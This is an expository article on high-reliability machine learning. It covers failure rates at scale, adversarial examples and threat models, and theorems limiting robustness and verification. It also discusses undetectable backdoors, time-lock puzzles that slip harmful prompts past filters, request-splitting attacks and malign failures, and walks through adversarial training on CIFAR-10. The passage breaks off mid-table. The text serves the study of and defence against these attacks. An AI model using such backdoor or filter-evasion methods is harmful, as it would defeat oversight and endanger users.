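# High-reliability machine learning: whether it can be achieved in hard settings, and how it could be verified

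## What high reliability means and what makes a setting hard

High-reliability machine learning is the study of how to build trained models that almost never fail, and how to tell whether a given model meets that standard. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. All such models make mistakes. In most uses the mistakes do little harm, as when a model recommends a poor film or mistranslates a menu. In other uses, even rare mistakes can be serious. The vision system of a self-driving car must not miss a pedestrian, and a chatbot with a billion users should not give even one of them working instructions for a nerve agent.

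### Failure rates and scale

A system's failure rate is the probability that it produces a forbidden output on an input drawn from a stated distribution. A rate quoted without its distribution has no clear meaning, because the same spam filter can fail at different rates on a university's mail and a bank's. Engineers often count reliability in "nines". Three nines means 99.9% reliability, or one failure in a thousand inputs.

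The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of uses, so even a rate of one in a million (six nines of reliability) leads to about a thousand failures in a billion uses. In mid-2025, ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure rate would mean more than 2,500 failures a day.

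When even one failure is too many, what matters is the chance of at least one failure across all uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compute this as one minus the product of every query's chance of not failing. For a constant failure rate p and n independent uses, this is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a million uses, and a failure is almost certain over a billion. For the chance of any failure in a billion uses to be 1%, p has to be about 10⁻¹¹. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically contain only hundreds to thousands of queries. A thousand-query test of the one-in-a-million system would find no failures 99.9% of the time.

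### When an opponent picks the inputs

A failure rate measures average-case performance, which is the mean of the loss L(x) over a distribution of inputs x. Worst-case performance is the maximum of L(x) over a set of allowed inputs. The maximum does not depend on how likely each input is, so a bad input counts fully even if it is rare. The two measures can differ greatly. Brown, Carlini and colleagues noted in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) that image classifiers with superhuman average accuracy still made blatant errors, often with high confidence, so trusting a model only when it is confident does not solve the problem.

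The gap may not matter much as long as nobody searches for the worst input. An adversarial example is an input chosen on purpose to make a model fail, and it can look ordinary. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) stress that what counts is who supplied the input. They describe a "test set attack" in which the attacker submits unaltered, ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. At a failure rate of p this takes 1/p attempts on average, or about a hundred for a classifier that is right 99% of the time. The attack requires no expertise. Users of a phone app that classifies photographs as hot dogs or not fooled it with, among other things, a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

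Attackers who search for a model's errors do much better than those who wait for one to occur. Gilmer and colleagues report that, on one artificial data set, an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose failure rate on random inputs was below 10⁻⁸. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a text filter trained to block descriptions of injury. The filter let through roughly 3 in 100,000 outputs on ordinary prompts, yet paid contractors needed only 20 minutes on average to write a text that beat it. Attackers can also reuse or publish any input that works, so the failure rate on ordinary traffic is not the relevant measure of reliability against them.

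It can become relevant again if the attacker's means are limited, for instance because a website bans an account after its first forbidden upload. Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can change, what they know and what resources they have. White-box access is one extreme of knowledge, in which the attacker has the model's internals and training data. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times.

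Settings also differ in how much an attacker can change the input, and Gilmer and colleagues tie most of these levels to real cases. A pirate who wants to stream a boxing match past a copyright detector can crop or re-film the picture as long as viewers can still follow the fight. A spammer can write a whole message from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold anything in front of it, so this is an unrestricted attack, meaning that any input is allowed. The most limited attack is the bounded perturbation, a change that stays within a small, fixed numerical distance of the original, such as shifting no pixel of an image by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. Many papers study bounded perturbations, but Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible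 and found no compelling example. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock the sign over instead of altering it invisibly.

### High-stakes reliability

Some systems need this level of reliability even without a human attacker, because a single failure would be a disaster. Ziegler and colleagues define a high-stakes reliability setting by an average-case performance metric, which measures how well the system does its intended task, and a notion of catastrophic failure, something that must not happen even once in deployment. The goal is to avoid catastrophe while still scoring well on the task. Without the performance metric, the problem would be trivial, since a system could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing.

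The definition assumes that during training some process can recognise a catastrophe in any new example, but that running it on every output in deployment is impractical. Ziegler and colleagues have in mind human reviewers, who could closely examine a few tens of thousands of outputs but not hundreds of millions. The model therefore has to get things right without them. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Ziegler separated this from a second difficulty, which is that people may be unable to judge whether an advanced system's action was good. High-stakes reliability is the problem that remains if that second difficulty is assumed to be solved.

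Not every safety argument requires such high reliability. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) limits part of its reasoning to low-stakes settings, where developers can accept a few mistakes and correct the system by continuing to train it while it is in use. Developers can't rely on later correction when a single mistake could be catastrophic.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed an earlier form of the definition in 2016, in a post that he republished as *Learning with catastrophes* (2019). His version has an oracle that labels any course of events as catastrophic or not, and that the system can consult in training but not in action. Given unlimited queries to the oracle, the solution is easy to describe:

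1. Run the system in every possible environment.
2. If any run ends in catastrophe, add that run to the training data with a penalty and start again.

This process converges for a competent learner. The obstacle is step 1, which requires a search that grows exponentially. As a substitute, Christiano proposed adversarial training, which means repeatedly searching for inputs on which a model fails and training the model on them.

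Christiano also assumed that some policy never leads to catastrophe, whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this is a strong assumption. If the oracle's verdict depends only on outcomes, then for any catastrophic outcome there is some environment that produces it no matter what the system does, so no policy is safe. Christiano's wording avoids this problem because it counts a run as catastrophic only if the system itself made a terrible decision on plausible observations. But as Shah observed, the guarantee then covers only the catastrophes that somebody could have foreseen, not all of them. This narrower guarantee is probably the only one that any designer could meet.

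Nobody could directly measure whether a system never fails, so Ziegler and colleagues proposed two proxies: the failure rate on inputs that people wrote specifically to cause failures, and the time it takes to find a new failure with a given style of attack. Both depend on the attackers' skill.

### Easy and hard settings

Five features of a setting do most to decide how difficult high reliability is.

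| Feature | Easier | Harder | What the harder case takes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs open to the attacker | Small bounded changes to an ordinary input | Any input | A limited region to search or to prove things about |
| Recognising a failure | Automatic check | Human judgement | Cheap labels in unlimited number |
| Attacker | Fixed method | Adapts to the defence | The chance to train against the attack beforehand |
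| Refusal | Model may decline | Model has a duty to answer | A safe default output |
| Operating environment | Known | Open | Test data that match real use |

The top two rows are connected. If an attacker may shift each pixel only slightly, a picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the original label applies and a program can count the errors. If the attacker may submit any input, a person has to judge each one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that language models fall on the hard side of both rows. Developers want certain outputs never to appear, whatever the prompt, so the prompt has no obvious natural bound, and "harmful" has no formal definition. They add that even the easier problem, robustness to small perturbations, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

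Researchers often use another language model as the judge, which introduces errors of its own. Many automated judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence built on a filter that resembles the judge can also score almost perfectly while the filter and the judge miss the same cases. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) cites findings that such judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Better models presumably make better judges, but the problem remains circular because, as Ziegler told Filan, anyone who had a more reliable automatic judge of failures should have used it as the filter.

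Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard to stop a chatbot from ever producing certain content, because the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms and a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent. They are answering the argument that a flat prohibition might be simpler to enforce than a judgement that depends on context. An image classifier has to make the second kind of judgement, since it must output "guacamole" for images of guacamole and for no others.

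The difficulty of defending a model depends a good deal on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker commits to a method first, that method in effect defines a distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. If the defender moves first, the defence has to withstand every method attackers devise later, including adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. A good result against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness to new attacks.

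Allowing a model to abstain helps the defender, though how much depends on the task. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest that shows how the rows of the table can vary independently. Defenders submit a model that labels pictures as "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers get the complete model and may submit any picture that a panel of human judges unanimously finds unambiguous. One confident mistake breaks the defence, and the first model to survive 90 days wins. The conditions on inputs, judging and adaptation are hard, but the rule on abstaining is lenient, since the model may abstain on every adversarial picture as long as it correctly labels at least 80% of a private set of ordinary ones.

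A system that generates text can have similar freedom. The injury filter discarded about a quarter of harmless sentences with no noticeable loss of quality, because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. Filan contrasted this with Go, where few moves win, and Ziegler agreed that so much caution would probably reduce performance more on such tasks. A car on a motorway has even less freedom, because stopping suddenly is itself dangerous.

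The last row concerns the distribution over which a failure rate is defined. Self-driving cars encounter stop signs blown over by the wind and pedestrians with road signs printed on their shirts. Data from a trial release can bring the test distribution closer to real use, but Jones and colleagues note that these data do not account for changes over time. So in an open environment, even an accurately measured failure rate can go out of date.

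### Benign and malign failures

In 2018 Christiano proposed a distinction between benign and malign failures that would reduce how much of the reliability problem must be solved. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs badly. It may behave erratically, or it may serve an outside attacker, as a software vulnerability does. In a malign failure, the system keeps acting competently but pursues a goal that nobody intended. Christiano thought that eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. He thought malign failures were less likely, more dangerous, and possibly avoidable altogether.

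He attributes the asymmetry to the fact that only training makes a model capable. A part of the model that never does anything on the training data therefore cannot have become intelligent. Because a malign failure requires intelligence, it must use machinery that was already active in training, where overseers could in principle have examined it. Benign failures don't need such machinery and can occur anywhere in the input space that training didn't cover.

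The argument is suggestive but not rigorous, and Christiano himself called the hope of a sharp boundary highly speculative. His example of a case that falls on both sides is a system that predicts human preferences slightly wrongly and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies its prediction. The original error is only incompetence, but the search turns it into competent action against what people want.

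He saw three ways to get worst-case guarantees. Adversarial training uses an adversary to search for inputs that cause catastrophe, then trains the model on them. Verification looks for a proof, called a certificate, that no input in a stated set makes the model violate a stated property. Transparency means examining a model's internal workings to learn when it would fail.

### Two separate questions

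One question is whether a reliable enough model can exist and whether training can produce it. Another is whether anyone could know that they had one. Answering yes to the first does not settle the second, because a developer might train a model that would never fail and have no way to tell it from one that fails once in a trillion uses.

The interview with Filan mentions a hypothetical model that misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with 80 zero bits. (A hash function turns a text into a string of bits that looks random.) The failure is meant to be too rare for testing to find but common enough to occur in large-scale use. 80 bits makes it too rare to occur even in large-scale use, since at 2.5 billion prompts a day it would take more than a trillion years to appear. If the trigger were 40 zero bits instead, about one input in 1.1 trillion would cause the failure. The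 same traffic would then produce it about once every fourteen months, while a test of a billion random inputs would miss it 99.9% of the time. Someone who knew about the trigger could find a matching input by computing hashes, without querying the model.

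## Theorems about the limits of robustness and of verification

Researchers have proved theorems that seem to rule out both achieving high reliability in hard settings and verifying it. Some limit how robust a trained model can be, and others limit what anyone can check. All of them rest on assumptions, and the limits need not hold for a system designed to violate one of those assumptions.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable to adversarial examples:

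1. No robust classifier exists.
2. One exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but finding it takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) later added a fifth possibility, that a robust classifier may exist, and may even be known, but takes too long to run.

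Most of the robustness theorems concern bounded perturbations. Their limits also hold for attackers with more freedom, because those attackers can still make small changes.

### High-dimensional geometry

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (better known as *Adversarial Spheres*), studied an artificial task in which a model has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in d dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.3. They proved that if a model fails on a fraction m of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about z/√d, where z is the number that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability m.

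The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the smallest boundary for their size. Of all error regions with a given area, a round cap centred on a pole is the farthest from other points. In high dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. A cap that contains a fraction m of the sphere therefore begins at height z/√d. A typical point has a height near zero, so it is about z/√d away from the cap, and error regions of other shapes are even closer.

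With 1,000 dimensions the numbers are as follows.

| Failure rate m | z | Average distance to the nearest error, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 3.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.15 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 0.19 |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03 | 0.22 |

For comparison, two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart. Making errors a million times rarer, from one in a thousand to one in a billion, only doubles the distance. By the same formula, a distance of 0.5 would require a failure rate of around 10⁻⁵⁶.

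Trained networks behaved much as the theorem predicts. One network made no errors on 20 million random points in 500 dimensions, yet the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was only 0.18.

The theorem applies only if m is above zero, so it does not limit a model that makes no errors. Such a model is possible on this task, because a program that measures the length of the input is always right. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network with quadratic units, which reached a perfect solution when it had unlimited fresh data. With a million training examples, 325 of its 500 coefficients were wrong. It still had adversarial examples, although its estimated failure rate was 10⁻²⁰, which no test could distinguish from zero. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that gives a nearly perfect robust classifier for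 the spheres from a modest amount of data.

The same geometry applies to strings of bits. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a result that an attacker can raise a classifier's error from 1% to 50% by flipping on the order of √n bits of an n-bit input.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that does not start from a failure rate. Take any rule that divides a sphere among several classes, and choose a class that gets at most half of the surface. The other classes then cover at least half, and the points within a short distance ε of them cover almost everything. For a random member of the chosen class, the rule either gives the wrong label or gives a different label somewhere within ε. The probability of this is at least

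1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2),

where V is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform spread over the sphere. With d = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and a class that is spread evenly over half the sphere (V = 2), the probability is above 99%. But the bound becomes empty once V exceeds about 236, so it has no force for classes that are tightly concentrated. Shafahi and colleagues proved similar results for images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. Those results are weak for attackers who can change every pixel by a small amount, which is the case that most experiments study.

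Another weakness is that the definition of an adversarial example includes any nearby point that gets a different label, even if that label is correct. Classes that fill the whole sphere must meet somewhere, and in high dimensions most points are near a border, so even a perfect classifier would have "adversarial examples". *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar objection to a related theorem. The theorem's bounds apply equally to human vision, so they cannot explain why people easily recognise images that fool a model.

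*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the geometric approach to convolutional image-processing networks with random weights.

### How much data robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues studied two classes of normally distributed points in d dimensions, centred on θ and −θ. The coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each coordinate is up to about d^(1/4). Any single coordinate therefore predicts the class poorly, but all d together identify it well. One labelled example is enough to build a classifier with at most 1% error.

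Robustness requires more examples. If an attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε, the number of examples must grow roughly as ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor. This holds for every learning algorithm, however much computing power it has. After only a few examples, the best estimate of the centre θ is small in every coordinate. The attacker can therefore subtract the estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other without exceeding ε. The training data then gives no way to tell the two classes apart, so no classifier learned from it can do better than chance.

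How much data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate of an input is either +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value then removes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough. Adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the amount of data needed for robustness on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

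Bubeck and colleagues found that a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If one of N candidate classifiers is robust, the number of examples needed to find it grows only with the logarithm of N. For a task like that of Schmidt and colleagues, that number is at most proportional to d. However, the procedure compares all the candidates, which can take exponential time.

### How large a robust model must be

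Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, related a model's robustness to its size. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. If L is low, small perturbations cannot have large effects. They proved that if a model with k parameters fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise level, L must be at least of order √(nd/k), up to logarithmic factors. Keeping L below a fixed constant therefore takes about nd parameters, whereas fitting the examples without limiting L takes only about n.

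The proof works by counting functions:

1. If the inputs satisfy an isoperimetric condition, a smooth function has almost the same output on nearly all of them. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L therefore matches n random labels with probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²).
2. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a model with k parameters can represent about exp(k) meaningfully different functions.
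3. The chance that any of these functions fits the data is at most the product, exp(k − nd/L²). This is tiny unless k is at least about nd/L².

The theorem also assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the parameter values are not extremely large. Bubeck and Sellke estimated, in a calculation they called "highly speculative", that a robust model for ImageNet, a set of about 14 million photographs, needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Networks then being trained for robustness on it had 10⁸ to 10⁹. The estimate depends on a guess about the effective dimension of photographs, which is much smaller than the number of pixels.

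The obvious response is to build larger models, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that a larger model will be smooth. Another response is to stop training before the model fits the noise. Training a large model and compressing it into a small one doesn't help, because nearly the same bound applies to the small one.

The isoperimetric condition matters a great deal. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), about n parameters may be enough for some other distributions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) gives a bound of order n^(1/d) for any bounded data. With n = 10 million examples in d = 100 dimensions, this is about 1.2, which is hardly a constraint.

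### When a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which computation is the only obstacle to learning a robust classifier. An ordinary classifier is easy to learn, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to determine a robust one. But any algorithm that uses the data only through averages needs exponentially many steps to find the robust one. Most standard training methods, including stochastic gradient descent, use the data this way.

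The later paper has a simpler construction. One class consists of random bit strings, and the other consists of strings from a pseudo-random generator whose secret key is a pair of large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can classify the strings efficiently, and a classifier exists that tolerates very large changes to them. Without the primes, no efficient learner can do much better than chance unless a standard assumption of cryptography is false. To make ordinary learning easy, each input also includes one small extra number that reveals its class. A normal training procedure would presumably rely on this number, so an attacker only has to alter it to leave the learner with strings it cannot tell apart.

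This proves that a robust classifier can exist without being learnable in practice. It is much less certain that this explains the failures of real systems, because nobody has shown that recognising a pedestrian is hard in the way that breaking a code is. People also recognise pedestrians quite robustly, which is evidence that some efficient solution exists.

Computational hardness can help the defender as well. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs tasks in which adversarial examples exist but an attacker with limited computing power is unlikely to find them. That would be enough for security but would not provide a certificate.

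### Checking a finished model

To certify a trained model, a verifier must determine whether any input in a stated set leads to a forbidden output. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that this problem is NP-complete for networks made of ReLUs, units that output max(0, x). Nobody knows a fast general method for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would yield fast methods for all the others.

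The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and the question is whether all the clauses can hold at once.

1. Each variable in the puzzle becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. Each clause becomes a unit that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)). This equals 1 if any of a, b and c is 1, and 0 otherwise.
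3. A final unit adds up the results. With n clauses, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the total reach n.

A fast verifier for all networks would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the original proof, and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

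Verifying a ReLU network is hard only because it is unknown which ReLUs are active, that is, which have a positive input. Once a verifier fixes that pattern, the network is linear and standard methods can check the property in polynomial time. A network with r ReLUs has at most 2ʳ patterns, so verification is tractable if r stays below a fixed bound. Practical verifiers can also skip most of the patterns. Katz and colleagues used one to prove useful properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, enough for about 10⁹⁰ patterns.

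Rice's theorem, from 1953, is stronger because it applies however much time the verifier has. If some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For any program A, we can write a new program that runs A and then produces a forbidden output. The new program is dangerous exactly if A eventually stops, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing had proved unsolvable.

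Rice's theorem applies to programs that can use unlimited memory. A language model with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision has only finitely many possible inputs, so in principle a verifier could try them all. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct, which programmers have done many times.

### Hidden backdoors and weak filters

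*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves theorems about rare failures that escape testing, like those of the model with a hash-based trigger. The paper considers a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client. In one construction, the company adds a component that checks each input for a digital signature. Inputs with a valid signature get whatever label the company wants, and all others get the normal label. Without the secret key, no efficient test that only queries the model can find an input on which it differs from a clean one.

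A client who inspected the code might notice the signature checker. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data, but it works only for certain kinds of model that contain many random numbers. The company draws these numbers from a distribution that looks ordinary but has a hidden structure. This can produce a classifier that nobody can efficiently distinguish from a robust one, even though every input to it has an adversarial example.

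A sound verifier, meaning one that never certifies a bad model, must reject the backdoored classifier. If it is also efficient, it must reject the honest version nearly every time, because otherwise its verdicts could be used to distinguish the two. No efficient, sound verifier can therefore reliably certify these models as robust, even when they are. The result depends on cryptographic assumptions and on the choice of model family. A client can avoid it by controlling the training or by requiring a type of model that comes with a proof.

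*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to filters for language models. Developers usually want a filter to use much less computation than the model it protects. A harmful request can be hidden in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a known amount of computation to solve. A model that can do this computation can read the request, but a faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Under cryptographic assumptions, there are therefore models that no efficient prompt filter can protect. The paper also describes a setting in which filtering the outputs is intractable.

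They conclude that safety has to come partly from the model itself. The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that any deployed model is one of them. It also leaves several defences open. A developer can give the filter as much computing power as the model, or let the filter read the model's internal state. The model could also refuse the request after decoding it.

### Three impossibility papers from 2026

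Three recent papers make broad claims about the limits of AI safety verification. Some add much more to the older theorems than others.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete (certifying every good model) and tractable (running in polynomial time) at once. The first half of the argument restates the NP-hardness result and Rice's theorem, and Agarwal describes the ingredients as "well established". She also acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not apply to deployed language models with fixed context windows.

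The second half makes a claim about all verifiers that is true only of those that query the model without reading its weights. Such a verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, and a good and a bad model may agree on all of them. Agarwal's example is a classifier that outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds a threshold θ, and that counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Anyone who can read θ can immediately tell whether the classifier is aligned. She also says that this barrier would remain if P = NP, meaning that fast methods existed for all NP problems. But Sälzer and Lange proved that checking a ReLU network against linear constraints is in NP, even with no bounds on the inputs. If P = NP, a verifier with the weights could therefore do this check quickly, soundly and completely.

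Agarwal's experiment has a similar problem. A fast, approximate verifier certified a small network on 49% of the region where the network was supposed to be safe, but failed on larger portions. She treats this failure as an instance of the theoretical gap. However, the network has only two inputs and 32 ReLUs, which divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the output is linear on each piece. An exact verifier could easily check them all. No theorem prevented a complete answer, and the verifier failed because its approximation was too loose.

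The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. In a theorem published in 1974, Gregory Chaitin showed that a fixed formal system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above a certain limit. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on this theorem to prove that for large n no such system can establish the combined statement "x complies with the policy and x has complexity above n". He concludes that a fixed verifier cannot certify all complex cases of compliance.

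The conclusion does not follow, because the verifier only has to prove the first part of the statement. If the policy is that a record must begin with a 0, half of all strings comply, including extremely complex ones, and a verifier can check any of them by reading one digit. As a remedy, Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which also assumes that a fixed checker can verify those proofs.

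*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) gives a more specific result. An AI system repeatedly proposes changes to itself, and a gate accepts or rejects each one. The designer wants the expected total number of accepted unsafe changes to stay finite while the expected number of accepted safe changes grows without limit. The result covers gates that classify changes by features on which safe and unsafe changes overlap. For these gates, lowering the chance of accepting an unsafe change also lowers the chance of accepting a safe one. If the chance of accepting an unsafe change at step n falls as 1/nᵖ, with p above 1, the total number of accepted safe changes is finite too.

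Scrivens describes the underlying inequality as standard and presents its application to repeated self-modification as new. The theorem covers every classifier of this type, but only some schedules of risk. If the risk falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n), a classifier may be able to meet both conditions.

Scrivens also calculates that, over a million steps with at most one expected false negative in total, a classifier can accept at most about 87 safe changes, while a sound verifier can accept about 500,000. The classifier's limit assumes that safe and unsafe changes are only one standard deviation apart on the relevant feature. At five standard deviations, the same formula gives a limit of about 600,000. The verifier's figure assumes that a proof is available for half of the safe changes. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a verifier accepted 35% of the safe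 changes, but its guarantee depended on estimated Lipschitz constants.

### What the theorems leave open

Real data are not spread evenly over a sphere, and this measurably affects how robust a network can be. Gilmer and colleagues searched MNIST for the error region farthest from typical digits. The one they found contained 1% of the digits and was on average 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network with a failure rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Geometry alone would therefore allow a network with about the same failure rate to be roughly five times as robust.

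Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the complexity of the images matters more to robustness than the number of pixels. If every pixel of a digit becomes a block of identical pixels, the dimension rises, but the best possible robustness, relative to the size of the image, stays the same. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also says that geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. The limits for photographs could still be severe, but they remain unknown because nobody can write down the distribution of photographs.

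Abstention weakens the geometric theorems further. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the classifier gives every point a label. If a classifier can instead answer "don't know", the labelled regions can be small and far apart. An attacker can still push ordinary inputs into the unlabelled region, so abstention helps only where the model can safely decline to answer.

The results on verification restrict designers the least, because they concern methods that must work for every model. A designer needs only one good model and a proof about it, so they can choose an architecture with few ReLUs or a small Lipschitz constant and discard any candidate that the verifier fails to certify. The verifier can be sound and fast while rejecting many good models, but the models that pass may be less capable than those it rejects.

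## Image classifiers under small, bounded changes

Researchers have studied robustness to small, bounded changes in images longer than any other kind of robustness, and it should be among the easiest kinds to achieve. The tests assume that these changes don't alter the correct label.

The usual data set is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. In the most common version of the test, the attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, includes for comparison one normally trained network, which has an ordinary accuracy of 94.78% and a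 robust accuracy of zero.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Nearly all the models that do better use adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is a picture, y is its label, and f_θ is a network with weights θ. The loss L is high when the network's output is wrong. S is the set of allowed changes, and E is the average over pictures. In the inner maximum, an attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss on one picture the most. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for weights that keep this loss low. The objective therefore uses the worst allowed change to each picture but still averages over pictures.

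For CIFAR-10, one training step went as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and add a random change within the limit to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each colour value, this gives the direction that makes the loss rise.
3. Move every colour value 2 steps in that direction. If its total change now exceeds 8 steps, cut it back to 8.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the picture has moved seven times.
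5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered pictures and their original labels, and adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss.

The first four steps are the inner search, called projected gradient descent (PGD). The last is the outer update, which is the same as in normal training except that the pictures are altered. Danskin's theorem justifies this update if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily during training.

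The guarantee in the formula depends on the inner search, which may miss the worst change. To see how often that might happen, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of a few images, and the final losses were all close together. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist. Robust accuracy measured by an attack is therefore an upper limit on the true figure.

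A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist the attack classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step version of the attack. With normal training, the same architecture classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. On MNIST, where simply rounding pixel values already helps a great deal, accuracy under attack was 89.3% even with much larger changes.

Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD attacks, the networks gave every picture the same label, although networks of the same size were accurate after normal training.

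### What robustness costs

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculated the compute for a training step in forward passes, or single runs of the network on a picture. A normal step takes about 3. In a common form of adversarial training, the inner search takes 20 passes (ten moves at 2 passes each), and getting the network's output on the original picture takes 1 more. The weight update takes another 6, because this method compares the outputs on the original and altered pictures. That makes 27 passes, about nine times as many as a normal step.

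Searching with a single large move takes much less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way could learn to resist only the one-move attack. Newer methods partly solve this. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a single-move method that outperforms some ten-move methods with about a tenth of the computation. But in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a strong single-move method still collapsed in half of its training runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy averaged 50.45%.

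Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with normally trained ones. The table shows average results for the three tests that limit how much each colour value can change. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes.

| Data set and largest change | Ordinary accuracy of robust models | Points below the best normal model | Points below a normal model of the same or similar design |
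|---|---|---|---|
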